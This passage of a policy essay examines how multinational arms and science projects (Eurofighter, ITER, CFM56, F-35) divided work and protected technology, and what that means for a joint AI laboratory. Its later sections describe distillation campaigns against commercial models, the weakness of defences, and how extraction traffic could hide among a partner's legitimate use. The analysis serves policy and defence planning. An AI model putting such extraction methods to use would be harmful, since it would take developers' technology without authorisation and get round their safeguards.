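The partners have to do a good deal of bargaining to turn percentages into parts. BAE builds the front fuselage and the fin, Airbus in Germany the centre fuselage, Leonardo the left wing and Airbus in Spain the right wing. The same percentages apply to the 42 systems inside the aircraft, the nearly 800 pieces of equipment in those systems, and the work of installing them. Airbus in Spain, for example, is responsible for communications. Rohde & Schwarz of Germany leads the work on the radio, which it shares with Leonardo's British and Italian sites, Indra of Spain and another German firm, LFK, so engineers in all four countries work on one radio. Each country also has its own final assembly line.

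NETMA, the governments' joint buying agency, adds up what each country's industry has delivered, compares the total with the agreed share, and settles the difference in cash or extra work. The count leaves out raw materials and cheap fittings. Work is credited to the country where a firm is based, whoever owns it. General Dynamics is an American company, but its work counts as British because it bought a firm based in the UK.

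Basing work shares on planned orders gives every government a reason to promise more aircraft than it will buy. In July 2009, according to Flight International, the four countries ordered only 45% of the aircraft they had proposed for the third batch. Each cut its order in the same proportion, so they did not have to renegotiate the shares. The UK took 40 of the 107 aircraft, matching its 37.4% share, but diverted 24 of its aircraft to Saudi Arabia and kept 160 in total for its own air force. It then said it was not obliged to buy more, because the 1997 agreement had capped what each country had to spend. Germany has since ordered more. UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds* reports a minister's confirmation that British firms will still get 37% of the work on further German and Italian aircraft.

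This looks unfair to Germany, but moving work is expensive too, because the new factory needs tools and trained staff while the old one loses both. The question had come up in 1995, after Germany's big cuts. The aviation journalist Barrie reported a warning from the British auditors that reallocating many tasks would be hard to do at an acceptable cost without further delay. Leaving the shares unchanged after 2009 had drawbacks, but it may have cost less than moving the work.

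### What the auditors blamed on work-share

The auditors' 1995 report came out while the aircraft was still in development. Development costs had risen by 23%, or £662 million, and the programme was three years late (Brown, 1995, *Eurofighter crash-lands in audit*). The RAF would have to spend another £104 million to keep old Jaguars and Tornados flying in the meantime. The auditors named work-sharing as the main cause of the delay, and the flight control computer was their clearest example.

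Eurofighter is unstable by design. This makes it agile, but it also means that a computer has to adjust the control surfaces constantly to keep the aircraft in the air. The partners divided the software for this computer into four parts. GEC Marconi, the British firm that put the parts together, found that they did not work properly and sent them back. The only rig that could test all the computers at once stood at DASA, the German partner, so GEC Marconi could only test them separately. When a foreign component failed, Matthews and Al-Saadi add, GEC Marconi had to return it to the firm that had made it and then start the tests again. GEC Marconi believed that it could have done the whole job alone for a third less. (It had an obvious interest in believing this.)

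The auditors advised that one company should lead future joint programmes. Some of the waste was bureaucratic. In one year the partner companies planned 585 meetings and held 796.

Sixteen years later, the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) put the British cost of development and production at £20.2 billion, 20% more than the government had approved, for 30% fewer aircraft. The approved budget was £3.2 billion for development and £13.5 billion for production, or £72 million for each of 232 aircraft. The new total came to £126 million for each of 160 aircraft, 75% more.

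Work-share cannot explain most of that increase. The entire £3.5 billion overrun was in development costs, which had more than doubled to £6.7 billion. Even if development had stayed on budget, each aircraft would have cost £104 million, because the £13.5 billion that officials had set aside to build 232 aircraft was enough for only 160. The auditors' consultants concluded that the production price of each one was similar to that of comparable aircraft, and that the 1996 estimate had been too low.

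The auditors then divided the £3.5 billion by cause. Changes to the aircraft's equipment cost £332 million. About £1 billion was mostly the cost of capital, a charge for money tied up in the project, which had grown because the project was late. The auditors attributed the remaining £2.2 billion to inefficient joint management, obligations to the other partners and difficult technology, which rigid work-shares had made harder, and said they could not separate these causes. Even if work-share had caused all of the £2.2 billion and the capital charges, it would account for £20 million of the £54 million cost overrun on each aircraft. The real figure must be lower, since one country working alone would also have struggled with the technology.

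The delay by then was 54 months. The auditors attributed 22 months to the joint arrangements and 32 to complex technology, again with work-share as an aggravating factor. Their findings support a narrower criticism than the headline figures suggest, because splitting the work did the most damage where the parts were hard to test separately, as with the flight control software, and probably less where a firm could finish a wing in its own factory and ship it.

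### The square-root rule

Defence economists use a rule of thumb that if one country could develop a system for a cost *C*, *n* countries together will spend about *C* × √*n*. If they split this equally, each pays *C* ÷ √*n*. With four partners, the total is twice the cost of a national programme, and each pays half of what it would have paid alone. With nine, the total triples and each pays a third. Under this rule, joining always saves money, but each extra partner saves the others less than the one before.

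Matthews and Al-Saadi trace the formula to Delpeche, a French official who published it in 1976, and call it a "back-of-an-envelope" estimate. Delpeche also guessed that development time grows with the cube root of the number of partners, which would make a four-nation project take about 1.6 times as long.

The most direct test is in the National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001), where auditors found five programmes for which British officials had estimated the total development cost of both the joint project and a national alternative.

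| Programme | Partners | Joint cost as a share of national cost, estimated | Same, by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196% | 200% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% | 173% |
| Tornado fighter-bomber | 3 | 161% | 173% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 141% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% |

The fit is so good that it is a little suspicious. All five figures are forecasts that officials made while choosing between the options. Nobody built the national versions, and the auditors acknowledge that they cannot check the estimates. The officials may also have known the rule and used it to make their forecasts. Later writers have treated the forecasts as results. Matthews and Al-Saadi, for instance, cite the Eurofighter figure as evidence that strict juste retour raises costs by up to 96%, although it was a forecast and covered every cost of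 cooperation, not just juste retour.

Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, seems to point the other way. Joint programmes, by this account, overrun their budgets and schedules about as much as national ones do, and technical difficulty explains overruns better than cooperation does. (Heuninckx worked for OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint arms programmes.) This doesn't contradict the rule, however. An overrun measures how far a project has drifted from its own budget, and officials who expect cooperation to double the cost will write the doubling into the budget. The 2001 audit fits this explanation. It attributed only £145 million of a £1.3 billion net overrun on joint development to cooperation. (The report prints this as 2%, but it is 11%.)

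Heuninckx also says each partner typically pays 70–75% of the cost of a national programme. That matches the rule for two partners, but under the same rule four partners should pay 50% each. Opponents of cooperation put the saving as low as 5%, once they include the cost of keeping old equipment in service when its replacement is late. The £104 million for Jaguars and Tornados was a cost of this kind.

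Delpeche's guess about time has less support. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that extra partners lengthen development, though its data were limited. The 2001 audit, however, found that 36 joint programmes slipped by an average of 28 months, and project managers blamed cooperation for 11 of them. On this evidence, a joint programme will probably cost more in total but less per partner, and the square root is a convenient approximation based on a few guesses.

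Joint production should recover some of the money, because unit costs fall as factories build more. Heuninckx cites a French estimate that producing 1% more raises the total cost by only 0.86%. At that rate, two countries that order equal numbers would save 9% on each unit, and three would save 14%. Consultants for the National Audit Office estimated that joint programmes achieve about half the economies of scale of national ones. Duplicate assembly lines reduce the saving, and cancelled orders reduce it further. In 1993 Germany cut its order for COBRA, a joint artillery-locating radar, from 28 to 5. The price of each radar would have risen by 25%, and the partners spent 42 months renegotiating.

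### ITER and payment in parts

ITER's members divide up components rather than contracts, and each pays its share mostly by making its components and shipping them to the site in southern France. These in-kind contributions make up about nine tenths of the construction cost. The EU covers five elevenths of that cost, about 45%, and the other six members cover one eleventh each.

The ITER members listed the machine's components and gave each one a fixed value in a special unit, worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. They divided the components so that each member's total matched its share. Each member then set up a national agency (the EU has one for all its states) to order its parts from its own industry. When a part arrives, the member gets credit for the listed value, whatever it paid.

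The method's advantages are that little money crosses borders, exchange rates hardly matter, and a member whose factory overspends has to pay for it. Each member also learns how to make parts of a fusion reactor, which is why it joined. None therefore wanted to give up the most interesting components, so the members split several of them. Six of the seven make superconducting cable. Europe and Japan share the eighteen giant coils, and Europe and South Korea share the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel ring that will hold the fuel. Workers on the site have to weld together sectors from factories on two continents.

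The weakness of ITER's division of work is that the people who must assemble the machine have little power over those who supply the parts. Under the ITER Agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the ITER Council can move a component from one member to another only with the consent of the members concerned, and can change the overall cost shares only by unanimity. A national agency that delivers late holds up everyone else but pays little of the resulting cost. The head of ITER can complain to the agency, but it answers to its own government.

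In 2013 an outside assessment of ITER's management, led by the American laboratory director William Madia, found the project in serious trouble. It urged the members to align their agencies' interests with the project's, draw up a realistic schedule and replace the director-general sooner than planned. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015 with more authority and a reserve fund for design changes, so members no longer had to argue over who would pay for a late change. This helped, but parts again failed to fit in 2022, when engineers had to repair vessel sectors from South Korea whose edges deviated too far from the design to be welded as planned.

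In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion and to switch the reactor on in 2016. In July 2024 the organisation presented a schedule with research starting in 2034 and operation with full fusion fuel beginning in 2039. It expected the changes to add about €5 billion to a cost already above €20 billion. Nobody knows the true total, because each member pays its own factories and doesn't have to tell the others what the parts cost. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

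Work-share is only one reason ITER has run late. It is also a first-of-its-kind machine built under nuclear safety rules, and a single country building it would probably have run late too.

### The A380's wiring

Airbus also had trouble fitting the A380 together, even though it was by then a single company. Each A380 contains about 530 kilometres of wire. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for the front and rear fuselage, and the sections went to Toulouse for final assembly. The German and Spanish teams were using version 4 of CATIA, a 3D design program, while the French and British teams had moved to version 5. The two versions did not exchange data reliably, so changes at one site did not always reach the model at the other. The software also misjudged how much room the aluminium wires needed to bend. When workers in Toulouse tried to connect the bundles, many were too short.

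Airbus brought roughly a thousand German staff to Toulouse to rewire the first aircraft by hand. Singapore Airlines received its first A380 in October 2007, more than a year late, and the rest of the programme slipped by about two years. In October 2006 the parent company, EADS, expected the delays to take €4.8 billion off its profits by 2010. Several top managers lost their jobs.

The 2001 merger gave Airbus one set of accounts and one management, but the design offices kept their own tools and habits. Making everyone use the same software in the 1990s would have taken a little time and hurt some national pride. No work-share rule required two versions of CATIA, so the failure shows that a division of labour can long outlast the politics that created it.

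### Three looser rules

**Balance across programmes.** France, Germany, Italy and the UK founded OCCAR in the 1990s partly to avoid balancing work against payments on every contract. Heuninckx explains that, under its convention, each state's work should match its payments across all OCCAR programmes and over many years. German firms can then do less on a helicopter and more on a missile, and project managers can pick better suppliers. This flexibility requires many programmes to balance across, and finance ministers willing to wait for a return that may come ten years later from a different project.

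It also needs governments to resist favouring their own firms. On the A400M military transport aircraft, which OCCAR manages, European governments pressed Airbus to choose an engine from a new consortium of British, French, German and Spanish firms over a cheaper Canadian one. Trouble with the engine's control software contributed to a delay of about four years, and the partner states agreed to put in another €3.5 billion. Eurofighter's flight control computer was a similar case.

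**Best value.** Partners in the F-35 are not guaranteed a share of the work. Their firms may compete for subcontracts, which the main American contractors award on price, quality and reliability. According to the National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025), British companies make at least 15% of each aircraft by value, although the UK is buying under 5% of them, and have won contracts worth £22 billion. Under juste retour they would have received less than a third as much work.

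But British firms can win work under the best-value rule only if other partners' firms lose it, and the other partners accept the rule because the United States has ordered about 80% of the aircraft and runs the programme. *Capturing Fortress Europe* argues that the Pentagon wanted partners to get American aircraft into the European market, and attracted them with work and technology. Four partners of similar size would have no dominant customer to impose the rule. The rule doesn't guarantee punctuality either. In 2023 the programme delivered 91% of its aircraft and all of its engines late, partly because of manufacturing problems.

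**A conditional share.** Intelsat's rule lies in between, since a member got its proportional share only if its firms were competitive. American firms were well ahead and won most of the big contracts, which annoyed the Europeans. Members still had reasons to stay because, as Forethought describes, each earned a return on its capital and could use the technical data. An organisation that sells a service can pay its members in money, whereas Eurofighter's partners could only get their money back as work.

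### Which parts of AI development states could split

A joint AI developer would face the same pressure to spread the work. The industrial cases suggest asking whether one partner can finish each part of the job alone and whether somebody can check that part before it is combined with the rest. Eurofighter's wings met both conditions, but its flight control software did not. CFM's partners set a clean boundary between General Electric's engine core and Snecma's parts, partly to protect secrets. A trained model has no such boundary, because a single process produces all its weights.

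| Part of the work | Can states split it? | How to count a partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, by language and field | Improvement in a small test model |
| Main pre-training run | Only with one team in charge | Computing delivered, adjusted for date |
| Core research team | No | Don't count it |
| Tasks and graders for reinforcement learning | Yes | Tasks that pass inspection |
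| Evaluation | Yes, and some overlap is useful | Tests completed to an agreed standard |
| Safety research | Mostly | Project budgets |
| Data centres for running the model | Yes | Capacity available to users |
| Applications | Yes | Leave to the market |

Data is the easiest place to start. A Polish team can collect and clean Polish text, or pay Polish engineers to write worked problems, without talking to the Italian team every day. The central laboratory can check the result by training two small models, one with the new material and one without, and comparing their scores. Paying by volume would be a bad idea, because a supplier can always produce more text, most of which would be worthless.

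Evaluation may be an even better fit, because the people who test a model for dangerous abilities should not be the people who built it. Duplicating this work is also useful, because two national teams that look independently for ways to misuse a model will probably find more of them than one team would. Eurofighter's four assembly lines, by contrast, mainly added cost. Safety research can also be split into separate projects, such as studying a model's internal workings or building monitors of its behaviour, but the researchers need access to the model, and sometimes to unfinished versions of it.

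Reinforcement learning is easier to divide than it looks. Sites in several countries can each run a copy of the model on thousands of tasks and send back the attempts and scores, which are small files. Partners can also write the tasks, for instance in chemistry or their own country's law. The drawback is security, since every site needs an up-to-date copy of the model's weights.

The main pre-training run is much harder to divide. After each step, all the chips must combine their proposed adjustments to the weights before continuing. Suppose two countries train a model with a trillion weights, each in its own data centre, and every adjustment takes two bytes. Each site must then send the other 2 terabytes per step, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a terabit per second. If the computing takes 10 seconds, the chips will be idle more than half the time.

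Engineers have ways around this. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023 in which each site takes hundreds of steps alone before the sites average their results, so the 16 seconds hardly matter. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model of 10 billion weights on machines in several countries. That is far smaller than a frontier model, and the method may lose quality at full scale. The largest companies also connect their own sites with much faster links.

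So partners could probably spread the hardware, but spreading control over the training run would be a worse idea. When the error suddenly jumps during training, the cause may be a bad batch of data, a bug in the code or a faulty chip, and the engineers need to look at all three within hours. If one country owned the data code, another the optimiser (the software that adjusts the weights) and a third the monitoring, they would repeat the problem with the flight control computer, and this time every hour of delay would leave very expensive chips idle.

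The core research team is harder still to divide. A fairly small group decides which experiments to run and which results to trust, and its members learn mostly by working next to each other. A quota of posts for each partner would get in the way of this. ITER has a milder rule, under which it appoints staff on their qualifications while "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts" in relation to contributions. A joint laboratory could work under that rule, provided the partners first agree on who leads, which the FCAS partners never managed to do.

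Cooperation may raise costs less for AI than the square-root rule predicts for aircraft, because most of the budget goes to chips and electricity, and a chip costs the same whichever partner orders it. If these make up two thirds of the budget and the rule applies only to the other third, four partners would spend 1.33 times the national cost in total, and each would pay a third of the national cost instead of half. Delay would add much more. At CFG's rate of growth in costs, the 11 months of delay that the British auditors blamed on cooperation would roughly triple the cost of matching the frontier.

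### What to count

Money is the simplest measure of a partner's contribution, but governments will want to contribute partly in data centres, which must then be valued. ITER's fixed credits would be dangerous here because chips lose value all the time, whereas a vacuum vessel sector can still be used if it arrives three years late. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years, a cluster that comes online a year late is worth about a quarter less, and the partner should get a quarter less credit. Credit should also depend on the computing that the laboratory actually receives, since chips are of no use while they wait for a grid connection.

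Hours of work are a poor measure for research because they reward slowness, but governments may still ask for them. According to the 2001 audit, Italy and the UK shared the development work on the EH101 helicopter mainly by man-hours because Italy's main motive was industrial.

It might be better to give partners use of the model in return for their money. A state that contributes a fifth of the money could have a guaranteed fifth of the capacity for running the model, which its hospitals, army and companies could use or sell on. Capacity is easy to meter, and the laboratory could then buy data, evaluation and safety research from whichever member's teams were good enough, on terms similar to Intelsat's. Some ministers would still press for a research centre in a particular city, and evaluation centres and data centres are the least harmful things to give them.

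Whatever unit is used to measure shares, Eurofighter's experience is a reason not to base them on promises. A joint developer could recalculate shares every year from the money and computing that each partner has delivered. The founders would have to make the recalculation automatic, because if it needed unanimous approval, a partner whose share was about to fall would block it.

The partners would also have to decide which companies count as national. Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Under the Eurofighter programme's rule, which treats General Dynamics as British, work given to DeepMind would count towards the UK's share. That might suit the British government, but it would do little for partners who joined to become less dependent on American companies.

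## Protecting the technology each partner brings

Once partners have divided the work, their engineers have to fit the parts together, and they can learn how another firm's technology works as they do so. A firm with valuable know-how may refuse to join unless it can keep some of it hidden. General Electric (GE) was able to do this with the CFM56, the airliner engine it developed with France's Snecma, but it first had to persuade the US government to let it export the technology.

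### An export licence for an engine core

In April 1970, executives from the French state-owned company Snecma met GE executives in Boston and proposed that the two firms build a new airliner engine together. Kennedy's *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (2019) tells the story from GE's side. Snecma had already talked to Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney without much success. It wanted to work with the core of the F101, an engine GE was developing for the US Air Force's B-1 bomber, and GE wanted an ally with the French government behind it.

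The firms planned to ship the core to France in 1973 and assemble it there with French parts, but the US government refused the export licence in 1972. According to Kennedy, Treasury Secretary George Shultz objected that a foreign government would get critical technology funded by American taxpayers years before the bomber entered service.

In early 1973 GE came back with a compromise, which Peter Flanigan explained to President Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs* (1973). GE would not export the core until late 1974. It would take charge of integrating the engine, and the most sensitive tests would take place in the United States. GE also offered the government a royalty of $20,000 per engine.

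The officials disagreed about the price. The United States had spent about $100 million on the part of the bomber engine that the new engine would use, and its contract with GE entitled it to recover $45–50 million of this from foreign sales. GE's royalty would bring in about $80 million, which implies sales of about 4,000 engines. The Defense Department wanted $100 million, half of it before GE had sold any engines. But the law did not allow the government to refuse a licence because the payment was too low.

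The Defense Department preferred an all-American engine and asked Nixon to put off the decision until after his summit with the French president, Georges Pompidou. The State Department wanted to grant the licence as GE had requested. Flanigan also supported granting it, mostly for commercial reasons. The engine would cost about $350 million to develop, which neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney seemed willing to pay alone, and a joint venture would make an all-European engine consortium less likely. Flanigan conceded that the venture would also make Snecma a stronger competitor.

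Nixon approved the licence on condition that France sign an agreement on physical security and the protection of the technology. He also required an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. A government that controls an export licence can ask for favours unrelated to secrecy, and a joint AI project that relied on American models or chips should expect such requests.

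### How the partners split the engine

The large fan at the front of a turbofan pushes most of the air around the engine's core. The rest goes into the core, where a high-pressure compressor squeezes it, a combustor burns fuel in it, and a high-pressure turbine takes enough energy from the hot gas to drive the compressor. The gas then passes through a low-pressure turbine, which drives the fan and a low-pressure compressor by a separate shaft.

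GE took the core, and Snecma took the fan and the low-pressure parts. Because the two shafts turn independently, the teams could work separately once they had agreed on the flow, pressure and temperature of the gas entering and leaving the core. Snecma needed those figures and the core's outer dimensions and mountings, but not the shapes, alloys or internal cooling passages of the turbine blades, which were hard to copy. The compromise gave integration to GE, probably because engineers learn most about a core's limits during that work, when they have to find out how it behaves if something else in the engine goes wrong.

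The accounts are just as separate. FlightGlobal, in a sponsored feature on the venture's fiftieth anniversary, explains that the partners split revenue equally but never share costs. CFM itself has almost no staff or assets. Each partner pays its own people and suppliers, owns the intellectual property in its own parts, and keeps whatever is left of its half of the revenue. The old Airbus partnership bought parts from its members, which gave them a reason to inflate their prices. At CFM each partner bears the full cost of its own waste, and neither has to show the other its books.

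The drawback is that a partner pays for its own improvements but gets only half of the extra revenue. If GE spent $10 million on a better turbine that raised sales by $15 million, it would lose $2.5 million while its partner gained. The firms therefore have to plan improvements together.

The venture went almost five years without a customer. CFM International dates its first order to March 1979, when United Airlines chose the CFM56 to re-engine 30 DC-8s. The engine then went into the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320, and by April 2019 CFM had delivered more than 33,400 of them, about eight times as many as GE's royalty estimate implied. Kennedy says GE promised the royalty only for several years, so the government did not share in most of this success. Including the newer LEAP engine, CFM's deliveries have passed 42,500. The partners have extended their agreement to 2040 and now also work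 together on materials, including those for carbon-fibre fan blades.

Snecma, now Safran, became a stronger engine maker, as Flanigan had expected. It designed its own core for the M88, the engine of France's Rafale fighter. But it has never launched a large airliner engine in competition with GE.

### ITER's licences

CFM's partners kept their technology separate, but the seven members of the ITER fusion project wanted to learn from each other, so they wrote detailed rules about who could use which technology. The intellectual property annex to their agreement, which the European Commission published in 2006, treats background technology and jointly developed technology differently.

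| Technology | Owner | What the other members get |
|---|---|---|
| Developed during the project | The member or firm that developed it | A free licence for publicly funded fusion research, and a commercial fusion licence on terms as good as any outsider's |
| Background, not secret, and needed to build, run or repair the machine | The original owner | A free licence for publicly funded fusion research |
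| Background, secret, and needed for the same purposes | The original owner | The chance to buy either a licence or the finished item |

The ITER Organization gets a free licence to use secret background know-how for building, running and repairing the reactor, and must pay damages for misusing that know-how. It owns any technology its staff develop and licenses it to every member. If two members create something whose features they cannot separate, they own it together. The licences continue even if a member withdraws.

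The option of supplying the finished item lets a firm with a secret process for making superconducting cable meet its duty to the other members by selling them cable. But the owner has to make only its "best efforts", which leaves it considerable discretion, and a separate article excuses members from any transfer that their export-control laws forbid. The rules also cover know-how only if it is written down, so they exclude what an engineer simply remembers. The rules have worked without much difficulty so far, but nobody sells fusion power yet, and members would find it harder to license a rival once there were power stations to sell.

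### The F-35's source code

The partners in the F-35 fighter argued about its software, which they could not change even though they would own the aircraft. Source code is the version of a program that people write and can edit. A customer with only the compiled version can run the program, but would struggle to alter it or find out exactly what it does. The F-35 depends on about eight million lines of code, so an air force without the source code needs American help to add a weapon or fix a fault.

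Britain, the only partner in the programme's top tier, pressed this point hardest. In March 2006 its procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain might not buy the aircraft unless it could operate and upgrade it independently. Two months later George W. Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have this ability, and in December Britain signed up for the next phase. But in 2009 a Pentagon official, Jon Schreiber, said that no partner would receive the source code. The Americans would write the updates at a centre in Florida and distribute them.

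The F-35 partners got control of some of the data that the aircraft's software uses. Britain, Australia and Canada set up a joint laboratory in Florida to write mission data files, which tell the aircraft what the radars and other threats in a region look like. Israel, which was not a development partner, negotiated the right to add its own electronic warfare equipment. These concessions let an air force adapt the aircraft to wartime threats, but not repair it alone.

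The aircraft's logistics system also sent maintenance data from partner countries to Lockheed Martin, the American manufacturer. Some partners worried about what the data revealed about their operations, so they paid for software that could filter it before it left the country.

### Know-how in the Franco-German fighter

France, Germany and Spain could not agree on how to share and protect technology on FCAS, partly because two experienced aircraft makers wanted to design the same aircraft. Dassault had built the Rafale and expected to lead. Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain, had engineers who had worked on Eurofighter. Germany wanted enough access to the technology to maintain and modify the aircraft without Dassault's permission. In 2021 Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, asked French senators how the firm could protect itself if it handed over its background know-how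 and the partners then cancelled the programme.

Trappier had a point, given that the project collapsed in June 2026. Germany's request was also reasonable, since it would have been paying for an aircraft its air force would fly for forty years. The governments reached a compromise in 2021 and signed a contract for the next phase in 2022, but the dispute resumed. The Jerusalem Post's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026) lists access to intellectual property among the causes of the collapse, along with control of the next phase and different requirements for the aircraft.

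A sealed module would not have solved this easily. Flight control software depends on the shape of the wings, the position of the engines and the weight of the weapons, so the engineers who write it have to exchange information constantly with those who design the airframe. An engine core has a much narrower interface with the parts around it.

### When a black box works

A partner can supply a component as a black box only if the partners can describe everything they need from it in a short specification. That was possible for the core of CFM's engines but not for the FCAS flight controls.

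Partners who rely on a black box also need to trust its owner to keep maintaining it. Snecma depended on its partner in this way at CFM, and later had a partner that depended on it. In the 2000s it formed a venture with Russia's NPO Saturn to make the SaM146 engine for the Sukhoi Superjet. Snecma supplied the core and Saturn the fan and low-pressure parts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the French side stopped supplying parts and repairs, and Russian airlines struggled to keep their aircraft flying. The black box had protected the French technology well, and Russia has since had to develop a replacement engine.

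The last condition is that people learn little about the box by using it. An airline can run a CFM56 for thirty years without finding out how to cast its turbine blades. Similarly, a country can receive enriched uranium from some plants without its staff seeing inside the centrifuges.

### A pre-trained model behind an interface

An existing laboratory could join a joint AI project and contribute a pre-trained model as its background technology, while keeping the weights on its own servers. The partners would use the model through an API, a simple interface that takes in text and returns text. A partner that wanted a version better at Finnish law could send examples to the laboratory, which would do the extra training.

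Relying on the laboratory to maintain the model is a bigger worry, because the laboratory could withdraw it, or its government could order it to, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The laboratory would also see the partners' requests, which might include medical records or military plans, so the partners would want something like the F-35's data filters.

Using a model reveals far more than using an engine does. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The original method, from 2015, trained the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Commercial APIs usually hide most of these probabilities, so developers now mostly collect written answers and train the student to predict them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a developer can have the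 teacher clean its training data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. None of these methods requires access to the teacher's weights.

Companies have distilled competitors' models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) collects later disclosures, in which Anthropic attributes another 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to Alibaba. All these counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. But Reuters'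 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, also describes the practice.

### How much distillation gives away

The most careful estimate, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), is that distillation can probably cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Part of the evidence is DeepSeek's published results from using its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

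| Model | Active weights | Contest maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher, and the smallest fell far behind. Epoch AI estimates that the data amounted to around 4 billion tokens (word fragments), a modest quantity, and warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

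If a threefold saving held for a whole training run, the leading run that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027 would cost a copier about $0.9 billion instead of $2.8 billion. The new European laboratory could pay for that run out of its initial funding of over €1 billion, but would have little left for experiments, which often cost more than the final run.

US officials think the effect is larger. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese firms and call distillation the core of their development strategy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. The agencies' details need some caution because their list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and another model includes some released after R1.

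Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150–400 billion tokens from Claude. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, and the gain can be very large in fields where the copier has no training methods of its own. But the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have made almost no difference. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start. The developer still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, so Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time.

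Lambert and the agencies disagree directly about one model. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks the dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from the AI company Zyphra, sides with Lambert on the general question. It points out that DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from a pre-trained base without any copied reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples. On this view copying is mainly a cheap substitute for paying them. (Zyphra says that it trains on other models' answers too.)

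Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation helps a developer. CNAS explains that a clean test would require training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap between American and Chinese benchmark scores has narrowed, but Chinese firms have also made real engineering advances. The skeptics seem right that distillation alone will not produce a leading developer. But a partner in a joint project would have much more than distillation, including its own researchers and computing capacity.

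### What the owner of a model could ask for

The usual defences against distillation would work less well against partners than against strangers. Anthropic looks for fake accounts and for huge numbers of similar requests, but a partner state would have genuine accounts and a good reason to use the model heavily. If 100,000 civil servants each sent ten requests a day, they would reach 16 million exchanges in 16 days, and a laboratory could hide a distillation campaign among them.

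Changing a model's answers so that other models learn less from them has also worked poorly. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to school maths problems. Without any defence, the small model got about 57% right. The strongest existing defence appeared to cut this to 34%, but the score recovered to 52% when training gave more weight to the most useful solutions. The defence therefore lowered the small model's score by only about five points, while making the larger model almost three times slower and about five points less accurate.

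A partner may not even need to train a model to benefit from a stronger one. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) compared how a strong and a weaker model handled the same tasks, then wrote up the differences as advice for the weaker model to read. This closed 75–95% of the performance gap between the two on spreadsheets, chess puzzles and a text-based game about household tasks. These tasks are narrow, but even a ministry with no AI researchers could take away this kind of advice.

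Hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning helps more. Lambert thinks answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning, although Allouah and colleagues found that a small model learned something even from the short summaries that commercial models provide. But the partners' safety evaluators may need the full reasoning to check whether a model is deceiving them. GE's compromise suggests bringing the evaluators to the laboratory for the sensitive tests.

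Further training changes the weights, which mixes the laboratory's background technology with what the project has developed. Under a rule like ITER's for inseparable inventions, the partners would co-own the result. They could avoid this by storing only the changes. If a weight was 0.31 in the laboratory's model and 0.35 after joint training, the project would keep the 0.04. All the partners could own this file of differences, which would be useless without the original weights. If the laboratory left, the other partners could not use the file unless a government or another trustee held a copy of the original.

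Since nobody can reliably prevent a partner from distilling the model, the agreement should say when distillation is allowed. ITER's distinction between public and commercial use would carry over fairly well. Members could train their own models on the joint model's answers for public services and research, and pay for a licence to do so commercially. The laboratory should also get more of its money at the start than GE did. GE could safely wait for its half of the revenue from each engine because Snecma could not make the core, whereas an AI partner could stop paying once its own model was good enough. The Defense Department wanted GE to pay the government half the money before the first sale. That looked excessive for an engine, but a laboratory could sensibly ask its partners for similar terms.

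## Protecting jointly owned technology from theft: the uranium centrifuge companies

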